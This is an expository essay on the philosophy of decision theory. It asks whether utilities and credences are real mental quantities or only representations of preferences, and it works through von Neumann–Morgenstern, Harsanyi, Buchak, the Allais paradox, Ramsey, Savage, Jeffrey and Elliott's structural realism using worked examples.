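The climber has complete and transitive preferences over ropes and can easily apply her rule, but no real-valued utility function represents her preferences. This seems to favour the view that preferences come first. If a person can have preferences without having real-valued utilities, then preferences cannot in general consist in such utilities or depend on them. A constructivist can accept the example, since on his view it only means that some patterns of preference cannot be represented by real numbers.

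But a realist can say that the climber evaluates each rope separately for strength and colour, and considers colour only when ropes tie on strength, instead of giving each rope a single real number. This is surely the natural explanation of her ranking. Someone who prefers a single number can have one by extending the number system. Rizza shows that the lexicographic ordering of the plane has very simple utility functions if we allow numbers that violate the Archimedean property, the rule that enough copies of any positive quantity exceed any other. Let ε be an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than every positive real number. Then r + εs represents the climber's preferences, because even the best colour adds less than any real difference in strength.

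This reply defends realism against the counterexample but gives no support to realism. If we may choose the scale after seeing the preferences, every preference ordering has a representation. We can assign each option to the group of options that the agent finds equally good, and rank the groups as she does. This only restates her preference ordering, so it cannot explain that ordering. To show that the climber's two evaluations are real, the realist needs evidence of them beyond their fit with her ranking.

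The counterexample also depends on distinctions that nobody can make. No climber can tell ropes apart to infinitely many decimal places, and if we round the scores to whole percentages, 101r + s represents her ranking. Rounding hardly changes how she thinks, since she still refuses to trade strength for colour, and a multiplier of 102 or 1,000 would work as well as 101. In this example, whether a utility function exists therefore shows very little about her mind.

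Nora's jobs are a more serious problem for the view that utilities are like weights, because the example needs only four options and an ordinary kind of hesitation. If she desired each job with a definite overall strength, and preferred whichever she desired more, she would either prefer one of any two jobs or be indifferent between them. The realist must allow either that she has several desires with no fixed exchange rate between them, or that some desires have no exact strength. Both are plausible claims about people, but accepting either means giving up the idea that each option has one number.

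Coffee is a better case for the realist. Luce wrote that utility "is not perfectly discriminable", which suggests that there is something to discriminate even when the drinker has no preference between two cups. A constructivist can answer that we placed the cup with 0 grains of sugar above the cup with 1 only by using her other preferences, about a third cup. That is correct about the evidence, but it doesn't explain why those other preferences are so orderly. The obvious explanation is that a little more sugar makes the coffee taste a little sweeter, whether or not she notices. The realist would still have to show that her desire for the coffee varies with its taste.

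## What do utility numbers measure when choices involve risk?

Nora prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, but this ranking doesn't show whether coffee is nearly as good as tea for her or hardly better than water. Her choices among gambles can show more. Suppose she can have either coffee or a lottery ticket that gives her tea or water. She takes the ticket if it almost certainly gives tea, and the coffee if the ticket almost certainly gives water. She should be indifferent at some chance of tea in between, say 0.7.

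We can set u(tea) = 1 and u(water) = 0. The ticket's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. If Nora ranks lotteries by expected utility, coffee must have the same utility as the ticket, so u(coffee) = 0.7. In general, if the best option A has utility 1, the worst option C has utility 0, and an agent is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C, then u(B) = 0.7.

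The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested this method in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed it in 1944.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Why suppose that Nora ranks lotteries by expected utility at all? Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this from conditions on her preferences. Write pA + (1 − p)B for a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may themselves be lotteries. The theory treats a lottery over lotteries as the same option as a simple lottery with the same final chances. The conditions are:

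- **Ordering:** her preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive.
- **Continuity:** if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.
- **Independence:** for any C and any p greater than 0, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no modest gain is worth even the smallest chance of them. Some people think death is such an outcome, and that they would never risk it for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, although a car might kill them on the way.

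Independence rests on the idea that we can ignore whatever two lotteries have in common. Suppose Nora gets C if a coin lands tails, whichever lottery she chooses. Her choice matters only if the coin lands heads, when she gets either A or B. So it seems she should choose between the lotteries as she would choose between A and B.

To see how the conditions produce expected utility, take a lottery that gives Nora coffee or water with equal chances. She is indifferent between coffee and the ticket with a 0.7 chance of tea, so by independence she is also indifferent between this lottery and one that replaces the coffee with that ticket. The new lottery gives tea with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and water otherwise. This probability equals the expected utility of the original lottery, 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35.

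We can make the same substitution in any lottery, replacing each outcome with an equally good ticket for the best and worst outcomes. This turns the whole lottery into a single ticket, whose chance of the best outcome equals the original lottery's expected utility. By independence, Nora prefers a ticket with a greater chance of the best outcome, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

The converse also holds, so with finitely many outcomes, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the conditions if and only if there is a function u such that she weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first's expected utility is at least as high as the second's.

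Nora's preferences fix these numbers only up to the choice of zero and unit. Suppose we instead put water at 10 and tea at 30. Her indifference then requires coffee to have 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 24. Each new number equals 20u + 10, where u is the old number. Whenever the expectations of two functions u and v represent the same preferences, v = au + b for some a greater than 0. This is called a positive affine transformation, and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is another example. Ratios of differences stay the same, so the step from water to coffee is always 7/3 as large as the step from coffee to tea. But since we chose the zero and the unit, it still makes no sense to say that tea has three times the utility of water.

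### Luce and Raiffa's warning

Nora's preferences among lotteries come first, and we choose the utility numbers so that the lottery she prefers has the higher expected utility. Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa thought that people who read the numbers as strengths of desire, and explain the choice of a lottery by its higher expected utility, have the explanation backwards. Their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957) includes this mistake in a list of common fallacies.

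Their list includes a fallacy about differences. Going from water to coffee adds 0.7 and going from coffee to tea adds only 0.3, but it doesn't follow that Nora would prefer the first change to the second, because she has only compared lotteries. It would also be a mistake to rate a lottery below a safer one with the same expected utility because its utilities are more widely spread, since the numbers already reflect her attitude to risk.

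Luce and Raiffa were right about what the theorem proves. It starts with preferences and shows that a utility function exists. But Nora might also have strengths of desire that lead her to rank lotteries as she does, and they might happen to match u. Calculating u from her preferences doesn't settle whether such desires produced those preferences.

There is a further obstacle to reading u as strength of desire. Let v = eᵘ, where e is about 2.718. This gives Nora's drinks new numbers:

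| | Water | Coffee | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0.70 | 1 |
| v | 1 | 2.01 | 2.72 |

On the first scale coffee is 70 per cent of the way from water to tea, but on the second it is only about 59 per cent. So v is not a positive affine transformation of u, and ranking lotteries by the expectation of v would get some of Nora's preferences wrong. We can instead combine the values of v using a weighted geometric mean, raising each outcome's v to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. For the ticket with a 0.7 chance of tea, this gives 2.72⁰·⁷ × 1⁰·³ = 2.01, which is exactly the value of coffee.

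This always works, because multiplying powers of e adds their exponents. The weighted geometric mean of v is e raised to the expected value of u, so it ranks every lottery as expected utility does. The theorem guarantees uniqueness only among functions that we combine by ordinary weighted averaging. More generally, according to *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018), every function that represents such preferences over lotteries either averages in this way or is a monotone transformation of one that does.

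Nora's choices therefore support u with averaging just as well as v with multiplication. If utility is a device for describing preferences, we can choose averaging because it is easier. A realist who thinks that u measures how much Nora wants each drink needs a reason to think that her desires for drinks produce her preferences among tickets by averaging rather than multiplication.

### Harsanyi, Sen and Weymark

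The same problem arose in a dispute about ethics. In 1955 Harsanyi used the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to defend utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing. Utilitarians had said little about why we should add up people's wellbeing instead of combining it in some other way. Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem seemed to supply the missing argument.

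Harsanyi's theorem concerns lotteries over what might happen to a fixed population. There is one ranking for each person, which orders the lotteries by how good they are for her, and one overall ranking. Harsanyi worked with preferences, but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem directly in terms of goodness. It assumes that all these rankings satisfy the axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and that if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

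These assumptions imply that the overall ranking ranks options by the expected sum of people's utilities, provided we scale each person's utility suitably. If those utilities measure wellbeing, this looks very much like utilitarianism.

Amartya Sen objected to the last step, and the economist John Weymark later made the objection precise. The theorem gives a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but it doesn't show that these utilities measure how well people's lives are going. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Sen thought Harsanyi's theorems were hardly relevant to social ethics.

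Suppose that v = eᵘ, and that two sisters can both have v = 10, or one can have 19 and the other 1. Their total v is 20 either way. But u is the natural logarithm of v, so adding their utilities ranks the outcomes in the same order as multiplying their values of v, and 10 × 10 is far more than 19 × 1. The ranking that Harsanyi derived therefore places the equal outcome higher. If v measures the sisters' wellbeing, he has derived a view that gives extra weight to the sister who is worse off, not one on which only the total matters.

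Sen thought he could use introspection, rather than observed behaviour or von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, to put numbers on people's welfare and on the gaps between their welfare levels. Harsanyi found Sen's objection baffling. He wrote in 1977 that if we evaluate policies by adding people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, then refusing to call those utilities welfare is a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

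Greaves suggests that Harsanyi and Sen may have disagreed because Harsanyi believed a quantity has a definite meaning only if there is a procedure for measuring it, while Sen believed a quantity can be meaningful because we grasp it intuitively. She thinks neither position is tenable. She also thinks that before decision theory, the word "wellbeing" did not refer to any particular one of the possible scales, so Harsanyi was free to make it precise by using von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and was not confusing that utility with some other definite quantity.

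"Strength of desire" may be vague in the same way. If so, there may be no answer to whether u or v measures Nora's desires until we say more about what the phrase means. This helps Harsanyi more than it helps a realist about desire, because Harsanyi needed a reasonable way to make a word precise, while the realist needs the resulting quantity to explain Nora's preferences.

In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) accepted that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored. But he denied that their proposal gave Harsanyi the normative support he needed.

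### Bernoulli's hypothesis

Long before von Neumann and Morgenstern, the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli used utility to explain the value of gambles. Buchak describes the puzzle that led him to this idea. A lottery pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each prize adds 50 cents to the expected payment, which is therefore infinite, but hardly anybody would pay a large sum to play.

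In 1738 Bernoulli proposed that people should maximise the expected utility of their wealth, and that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth. Each extra dollar then brings less satisfaction than the one before. The lottery is worth $2 to somebody with no other money, because the expected logarithm of the prize is the logarithm of 2. On this reading, which Luce and Raiffa warned against, satisfaction comes first and explains what people will pay.

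In *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, Broome (1992) defends what he calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, the claim that the best prospect for a person is the one with the greatest expected good for her. If this is true, and her utility function represents how good lotteries are for her, then her utility also measures her good on a cardinal scale.

Bernoulli's hypothesis could be false even if all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms hold. It implies that a life certain to contain 50 units of good is exactly as good a prospect as an even chance of a life containing 100 units or a life containing none. Somebody might think the certain life is better because it avoids the risk of a life with no good in it. She could still satisfy the axioms, but her utility would be a curved function of good, and the utility of the life with 50 units would be more than halfway between the utilities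 of the other two lives.

Broome argues that we also need to weigh good in other contexts. Harsanyi's theorem connects weighing good across possible outcomes with weighing it across people. Broome extends the theorem to time with the principle that a person's lifetime good is the aggregate of the good in her life at different times. On these assumptions, the same utilities determine how much good counts under uncertainty, between people, and between times, which is a reason to think they measure the amount of good.

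This is a serious reply to the point about v = eᵘ. We could still call v the amount of good, but we would have to take its logarithm whenever we weighed one benefit against another, and it would be odd if the real amount of good never entered these comparisons directly. One can resist the argument by denying that a life is the simple aggregate of its moments, for example on the grounds that a life that gets steadily better is better than one with the same moments in reverse order.

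The argument is about how good things are for people, though, and people don't always desire what is good for them. Applying it to Nora's desires would require evidence that the same numbers also describe how she weighs things when no gamble is involved, such as how long she would wait for each drink.

### Ann and Bob

Suppose Ann and Bob can each have either a sum of money or a ticket with a 50% chance of winning £100. Ann would give up as much as £50 for the ticket, but Bob would give up at most £20. They agree about the chance and are sure the ticket is genuine.

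If we set u(£0) = 0 and u(£100) = 1, the ticket has an expected utility of 0.5 for each of them, so u(£50) = 0.5 for Ann and u(£20) = 0.5 for Bob. If we read these numbers as strengths of desire, Bob wants the first £20 as much as the next £80, so he cares much less for further pounds once he has some.

But Bob may value every pound equally, so that £20 is worth 0.2 to him. In that case, he pays no more than £20 for a half chance of £100 because he dislikes depending on luck, and he gives that chance a weight of only 0.2.

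In *What Is Risk Aversion?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2017) discuss a similar pair with smaller sums and retell a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson that shows why this difference matters. A professional gambler refuses to swap a book he is fond of for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that the gambler is averse to risk. The gambler says this is nonsense, since he takes risks for a living. He refuses because a second and third copy would be of almost no use to him.

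Someone else might make the same choice because he hates gambling. Expected utility theory gives both people the same kind of utility function, curved so that each further copy adds less utility. A common defence of the theory is that it only has to represent choices, so it needn't distinguish between people who choose alike.

Stefánsson and Bradley object that we often want the theory to do more than summarise choices. We want it to explain why somebody made a choice, advise people who haven't chosen yet, or describe how a rational person reasons. For those purposes it matters whether Bob is tired of money or afraid of losing. The objection doesn't refute an economist who only wants to summarise choices, but it does mean he can't use Bob's curve to describe how Bob feels about money.

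### Buchak's risk function

Buchak developed a theory that can describe Bob's attitude to chances separately from his desire for money. As well as a utility function and probabilities, a person has a risk function r, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. To find the value of a gamble, list its possible outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

u(x₁) + the sum, for each j from 2 to n, of r(pⱼ) × [u(xⱼ) − u(xⱼ₋₁)]

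where pⱼ is the probability of getting xⱼ or something better. The formula starts with the least that the gamble guarantees. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the chance of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility.

For Ann and Bob's ticket, the worst outcome is nothing and the improvement is £100, so its value is r(0.5) × 1. Ann's r(0.5) is 0.5. If Bob values each pound equally, his r(0.5) is 0.2. One risk function that fits Bob is r(p) = p²·³², which gives low weight to any improvement that is far from certain.

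Bob's choices among tickets with a single prize may not show which account is right. Suppose that he follows expected utility with u(£x) = (x/100)⁰·⁴³, which gives £20 a utility of 0.5. Then a ticket that pays £X with probability p, and nothing otherwise, is worth £X × p²·³² to him. If he instead values each pound equally and has the risk function above, every such ticket has exactly the same value to him. A quarter chance of £100, for instance, is worth £4 on either account.

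A gamble with three outcomes works better. Bob gets £20 if a fair coin lands heads and the original ticket if it lands tails. Because he is indifferent between £20 and the ticket, the independence axiom of expected utility theory implies that the gamble is also worth £20 to him, whatever the shape of his utility function.

On Buchak's theory the calculation is different. Bob has a 0.75 chance of at least £20 and a 0.25 chance of £100, so with his risk function the gamble is worth

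0.2 × r(0.75) + 0.8 × r(0.25) = 0.2 × 0.513 + 0.8 × 0.04 ≈ 0.135

or about £13.50. If he insists on £20, he isn't weighting chances in this way. If he takes £14 instead of the gamble, expected utility theory cannot describe him, however quickly he tires of money.

### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known conflict with independence in 1953. In a version that Stefánsson and Bradley use, somebody draws one of 100 numbered tickets at random, and the prizes are as follows:

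| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L₂ | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L₃ | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L₄ | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁ and L₃ to L₄. They reason that L₂ guarantees them a million dollars, and they would hate to risk it for a small chance of more. With either L₃ or L₄ they will probably win nothing, so they may as well try for the five million.

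These preferences conflict with independence. Tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize in L₁ as in L₂, and the same prize in L₃ as in L₄, so they should make no difference to either choice. On the remaining tickets, L₁ matches L₃ and L₂ matches L₄. Anyone who prefers L₂ to L₁ should therefore prefer L₄ to L₃.

We can check that no utility function fits. Let u($0) = 0. Preferring L₂ to L₁ requires

u($1m) > 0.1 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m), so 0.11 u($1m) > 0.1 u($5m).

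But preferring L₃ to L₄ requires 0.1 u($5m) > 0.11 u($1m), which is the opposite.

In expected utility theory, a person can prefer L₂ to L₁ only if one million dollars has more than ten elevenths of the utility of five million, and can prefer L₃ to L₄ only if it has less. Someone with both preferences therefore has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for a million dollars, and asking better questions would not reveal one.

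Buchak's theory allows both preferences. If Bob values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p²·³², then L₁ is worth about $996,000 to him, slightly less than the certain million of L₂. L₃ is worth about $24,000 and L₄ about $6,000. Going from a 0.99 chance to certainty adds about 0.023 to the weight r(p), while going from a 0.10 chance to a 0.11 chance adds only about 0.001.

If Bob instead follows expected utility with the curved function above, he chooses L₁ and L₃. Other curved functions would lead him to choose L₂ and L₄, but none would give him Allais's combination.

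Some people defend expected utility by describing the outcomes in more detail, so that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than just winning nothing. Others think that the Allais preferences are irrational. On either view, those preferences are still evidence about how people choose. Bob's risk function doesn't fit everybody, either. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1979 that people tend to avoid risk when they have a high chance of a gain, but to seek it when the chance is low, as people who buy lottery tickets do.

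### Is dislike of risk a desire?

Buchak thinks that the risk function represents neither a belief nor a desire. In a passage Stefánsson and Bradley quote, she writes that it measures "how an agent structures the potential realizations of some of his aims". They don't see why this stops it from being a desire. Bob would rather hold £50 than a ticket with the same expected payment, so he will turn down bets and hedge his risks. He is trying to make the world fit his attitude, which is what Buchak says people do with desires.

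This argument is not conclusive. Ann also has preferences among gambles and arranges her affairs to suit them, but it doesn't follow that her rule of averaging is something else she desires. Bob's rule may likewise be how he gets from his desires for money to his preferences among tickets.

Stefánsson and Bradley instead let people desire chances themselves. They start from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which propositions have both probabilities and degrees of desirability, and add propositions about chances. Bob can then value every pound equally, with £20 at a desirability of 0.2, and give the proposition that he has a half chance of £100 the same desirability. This describes his attitude to risk as a weak desire to have £100 depend on a coin toss, without a separate risk function.

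Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is inconsistent with this, because it requires the value of a lottery to be the average value of its prizes. Stefánsson and Bradley call this requirement Linearity. They connect it with Chance Neutrality, the view that if you learn you have won a lottery, then learning that your chance of winning was one in ten billion doesn't affect how good it is to have won. *Chance Neutrality and the Swamping Problem for Reliabilism* (2017) summarises their argument. If people match their credences to the known chances, Chance Neutrality entails Linearity. But the Allais preferences violate Linearity and seem rational, so a rational person need not be neutral about chances.

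The alternative matches the way people talk about risk. Someone who turns down a gamble often says she wouldn't want to have so much riding on it. But if each lottery can have its own desirability, we can fit nearly any ranking of lotteries by giving higher numbers to the ones a person prefers. To explain the ranking, we need some independent reason to think she has the desires those numbers represent.

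A coin with an unknown bias would help to separate this theory from Buchak's. Suppose Bob wins £100 if the coin lands heads, and he thinks it equally likely to have two heads or two tails. On Buchak's theory, this bet is worth £20 to him, like the original ticket. On Stefánsson and Bradley's, he has either a certainty of £100 or no chance of it, so the bet's desirability is the average of 1 and 0, and he should pay £50 if he values each pound equally. Most people prefer a fair coin to one like this. Bradley (2016), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances*, explains this by suggesting that chances may have diminishing marginal utility, so that the first half of a chance is worth more than the second. But if Bob valued chances this way, he would pay only £20 for the original ticket if he also valued each further pound less.

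### What no choice could reveal

Suppose Bob passes every test of expected utility. He is indifferent between £20 and the gamble that gives him £20 or the ticket, he never makes Allais's choices, and all his preferences fit u(£x) = (x/100)⁰·⁴³. It doesn't follow that he cares less about each additional pound than the one before.

He might desire £x with strength x/100, so that each pound matters as much as the last, and be cautious about how strongly his desires will be satisfied. He raises each strength to the power of 0.43 before averaging over the possible outcomes. This gives every lottery the same number as the curved utility function does, so he will make the same choices. We cannot tell the two apart by offering him more lotteries, just as we could not tell averaging Nora's u from multiplying her v.

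Bob could try to tell us which description is right. Like Hansson's gambler, he may know whether he is bored with money or nervous about risk, even if he can't put a number on it. Whether such reports are reliable is an empirical question, but they provide a kind of evidence that his choices among lotteries don't.

Choices among lotteries also don't show how intense a person's desires are overall. Suppose Ann and Bob are both indifferent between a week in Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of a week in Cardiff and a quarter chance of one in Amsterdam. If u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then Bangkok gets 0.75 for both of them. But for Ann the three cities may range from a living hell to a dream come true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it in a similar case, while Bob finds them all rather dull. If all of Bob's desires became ten times as strong, he would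 still choose the same lotteries.

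## Do preferences settle what a person believes and desires?

When Nora compared coffee with a ticket for tea, she knew the ticket's chance of winning, but most choices don't come with stated chances. If she leaves her umbrella at home, she may think it won't rain, or she may not mind getting wet. Her choice depends on both a credence, or degree of belief, and a utility, and a single choice cannot show how much each contributed.

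Ramsey, Jeffrey and the statistician Leonard Savage each looked for a way to derive credences and utilities together from a large enough set of preferences. A constructivist wants to conclude that believing and desiring are nothing more than having such preferences. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the three methods assume.

### Ramsey's first step

Ramsey described his method in "Truth and Probability", published posthumously in 1931. In it, a person compares outcomes, which are complete or nearly complete ways for the world to go, and gambles, which give one outcome if some proposition is true and another if it is false. Ramsey assumes that when people think such comparisons over, they come close to maximising expected utility. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, reconstructs the method and points out that Ramsey knew this theory did not fit all the facts.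 Ramsey thought it was still useful, like Newtonian mechanics, which physicists still use although they know it is false.

Nora's preference between two gambles usually depends on both her credences and her utilities. To separate the two, Ramsey began with a proposition that she believes to degree one half, which he could identify without knowing any of her utilities.

Take the proposition that the number of cars parked in Nora's street is even. She doesn't care whether it is. We offer her two gambles:

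- tea if the number is even, and water if it is odd
- water if the number is even, and tea if it is odd

Let c be her credence that the number is even, so that her credence that it is odd is 1 − c. The expected utility of the gamble with tea on even, minus that of the gamble with tea on odd, is

[c × u(tea) + (1 − c) × u(water)] − [c × u(water) + (1 − c) × u(tea)] = (2c − 1) × [u(tea) − u(water)]

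If Nora is indifferent between the gambles, this is zero, so either c = 1/2 or tea and water have the same utility for her. But we know she prefers tea to water, so c = 1/2. We can work this out without knowing how much she prefers tea.

We can now use the cars to compare differences in utility. Suppose Nora is indifferent between "tea if even, water if odd" and "coffee if even, juice if odd". All four drinks have the same weight of one half, so u(tea) + u(water) = u(coffee) + u(juice), which we can rearrange as

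u(tea) − u(coffee) = u(juice) − u(water)

The step from coffee to tea is therefore as large as the step from water to juice. If tea has utility 1, coffee 0.7 and water 0, then juice has 0.3. With enough outcomes, equal steps like these mark out a scale of utility, like the evenly spaced lines on a ruler.

We can then use the scale to find Nora's other credences. Suppose she is indifferent between coffee and a gamble that gives her tea if it rains tomorrow and water otherwise. Since tea has utility 1 and water 0, the gamble's expected utility equals her credence in rain. Coffee has utility 0.7, so her credence in rain is 0.7.

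The calculation for the cars relied on Nora's preferences and also on the assumption that her credences in "even" and "odd" add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* lists this among the presuppositions of Ramsey's definitions. If we call the two credences a and b and assume nothing about their sum, the difference between the gambles is (a − b) × [u(tea) − u(water)]. Nora's indifference then shows only that a = b, and both could be 0.4.

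The proposition about the cars must also be what Ramsey called ethically neutral. Nora must not care whether it is true, and its truth must not affect how much she values the drinks. A bet on her football team might fail this test, because tea may mean more to her after a defeat. Elliott argues that there may be no ethically neutral propositions. Ramsey's definition of them relied on logical atomism, a theory of the world's simplest facts that few philosophers now accept. Some of his gambles are also impossible if their outcomes are whole possible worlds, because each world already includes an even or an odd number of cars. Elliott proves theorems in Ramsey's style that don't use ethically neutral propositions.

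There is also a practical difficulty. Ramsey imagined persuading the subject that we had "the power of the Almighty" and could give her any world she chose. Jeffrey objected that anyone who came to believe this would change many of her other beliefs before we could measure them. Bradley suggests asking her to choose as if the options were available. That seems sensible, but our evidence then consists of what she says she would choose.

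It is unclear whether Ramsey was a constructivist. He thought that talk of degrees of belief has no precise meaning until we specify how to measure them. But he also called the degree of a belief "a causal property of it", roughly how far we are prepared to act on it. Elliott reads this as an early form of functionalism.

### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

In Savage's 1954 theory, people have preferences among acts. An act gives a consequence in each possible state of the world. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, gives Nora a soaking if it rains and a pleasant walk if it doesn't.

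Savage finds out which events Nora thinks more likely by attaching the same prize to different events. Suppose she would rather get tea if it rains than if her team wins, with water otherwise in both cases. Then she thinks rain is more likely than a win. This only ranks the events, so to get numbers Savage assumes there are infinitely many states, which lets us divide the possibilities into as many equally likely parts as we want. If Nora thinks rain is more likely than any 69 of a hundred such parts, and less likely than any 71, her credence in rain lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and a finer division narrows the range further. Once we have her credences, we can find her utilities as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. If her preferences satisfy all of Savage's conditions, exactly one probability function fits them, and her utility function is unique up to positive affine transformation.

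In Jeffrey's theory, people have preferences among propositions, such as "I take the umbrella" and "it rains", which we can think of as news. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory. In his theorem, preferences determine a person's beliefs and desires much less precisely than in Savage's.

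Suppose Nora is planning a picnic and thinks about tomorrow's weather. Here are two accounts of her mind:

| | Sun | Cloud | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence, account 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Utility, account 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Credence, account 2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Utility, account 2 | 0.67 | 0 | −2 |

To get from account 1 to account 2, we take each kind of weather, with utility u on account 1, multiply its credence by 1 + u/2 and divide its utility by the same number, so credence times utility stays the same. Both accounts give Nora the same preferences, including those about less specific news. "Sun or cloud" has utility 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43 on account 1 and 0.3 / 0.85 ≈ 0.35 on account 2, so on both she likes this news less than sun and more than cloud. "Sun or rain" has utility 0 on both, the same as cloud.

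But Nora thinks cloud more likely than sun on account 1 and less likely on account 2. Her desires differ too, since the step in utility from rain to cloud is as large as the step from cloud to sun on account 1 and three times as large on account 2. So preferences in Jeffrey's theory do not fix even the ratios of utility differences. We can always find a second account like this unless Nora's utilities are unbounded both above and below.

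| Theory | Objects of preference | Credences | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey | Outcomes and gambles | Unique | Unique up to positive affine transformation |
| Savage | Acts | Unique | Unique up to positive affine transformation |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Propositions | Usually not unique, and may disagree about which of two propositions is more likely | Change along with the credences |

### How unique is "unique"?

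Even in Savage's result, the probability function that fits Nora's preferences is unique only if we combine it with utilities by the rule of expected utility and give each consequence the same utility in every state. Lyle Zynda (2000) showed in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that we can represent the same preferences by credences that break the laws of probability if we use a different rule.

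Zynda's example replaces every probability p with 9p + 1. Nora's credence of 0.7 in rain becomes 7.3, and her credence of 0.3 in no rain becomes 3.7. Something she is certain of gets 10, and something she rules out gets 1. Her new credences in rain and no rain add up to 11 rather than 10, the value for certainty, so they are not just probabilities multiplied by a constant.

We also adjust the rule. To value a gamble, we multiply each outcome's utility by the new credence, subtract the utility once, and add up the results. For tea if it rains and water otherwise, this gives

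(7.3 × 1 − 1) + (3.7 × 0 − 0) = 6.3

which is nine times the expected utility of 0.7. The same is true of every gamble, because (9p + 1) × u − u = 9p × u. Multiplying all the values by nine doesn't change their order, so Nora's preferences stay the same.

We can also keep both the laws of probability and the rule of adding up credence times utility, and let utilities depend on the state. Suppose Nora's preferences among bets on tonight's match fit credences of 0.5 in a win and 0.5 in a defeat. They fit credences of 0.8 and 0.2 equally well if we multiply all her utilities by 0.625 in the state where her team wins and by 2.5 in the state where it loses:

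| | Win | Defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Original credence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New credence | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Multiply utilities by | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |
| New credence × multiplier | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As the last row shows, each outcome counts for as much as it did before, so every bet keeps its old value. On the new account, Nora is fairly confident of winning, but any difference between drinks matters only a quarter as much to her after a win, perhaps because she'll be too happy to care much what she drinks.

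Nora prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water whoever wins, but the strength of those preferences could still depend on who wins. No bet can settle whether it does, because Nora can choose what she drinks if her team wins but not whether it wins. Savage's theorem gives 0.5 only because he requires each consequence to have the same utility in every state.

### Which descriptions describe the same mind?

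For a constructivist, credences and utilities are only ways of describing preferences, so Zynda's numbers and the usual ones are equivalent descriptions of the same preferences. A realist has to say whether the two sets of numbers describe people with different beliefs and desires.

In a 2026 draft, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott distinguishes several answers. A numerical realist thinks only one set of numbers can be correct, so even multiplying all the probabilities by ten would misdescribe Nora. This is like thinking that a table can be 2 metres long but not 200 centimetres, and Elliott calls it a common view among students. A scalar realist allows only a change of unit. Elliott defends structural realism, on which much more drastic rewritings can describe the same mind if they keep the same structure.

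His model is length. If we join a 2-metre plank to a 3-metre one, the result measures 5 metres, so we add the numbers. We could instead represent a length of m metres by the number 10ᵐ. The planks then get 100 and 1,000, the joined plank gets 100,000, and we multiply the numbers. The planks haven't changed, and although we have to rewrite the laws of physics that mention length, the rewritten laws describe the same facts.

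Two decision theories have the same structure, in Elliott's sense, if we can translate one into the other in a way that meets certain conditions. In the simplest case, one fixed rule must turn each old credence into a new one, and another must do the same for utilities. Any credences that could go with any utilities before the translation must still be able to do so afterward, and the preferences must stay the same.

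Zynda's rewriting passes the test, because a credence of 0.7 always becomes 7.3 and the utilities don't change. So does a rewriting in which a credence of p becomes 10ᵖ and we value gambles by multiplying instead of adding. The rewriting for the football match fails, because tea's utility of 1 becomes 0.625 if Nora's team wins and 2.5 if it loses, and no rule can turn 1 into both. So a structural realist thinks the two accounts of Nora's attitude to the match are incompatible descriptions of her mind.

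Another rewriting uses a risk function like Buchak's. We square Nora's credences, so that 0.5 becomes 0.25, and add the risk function r(x) = √x, which turns 0.25 back into 0.5. On the usual reading, these numbers describe someone who makes the same choices as Nora but is less confident and more attracted to risk. One could also read the credence of 0.25 and the risk function together as a more detailed account of what Nora's credence of 0.5 consists in. Even then, the 0.25 alone doesn't represent what the 0.5 did.

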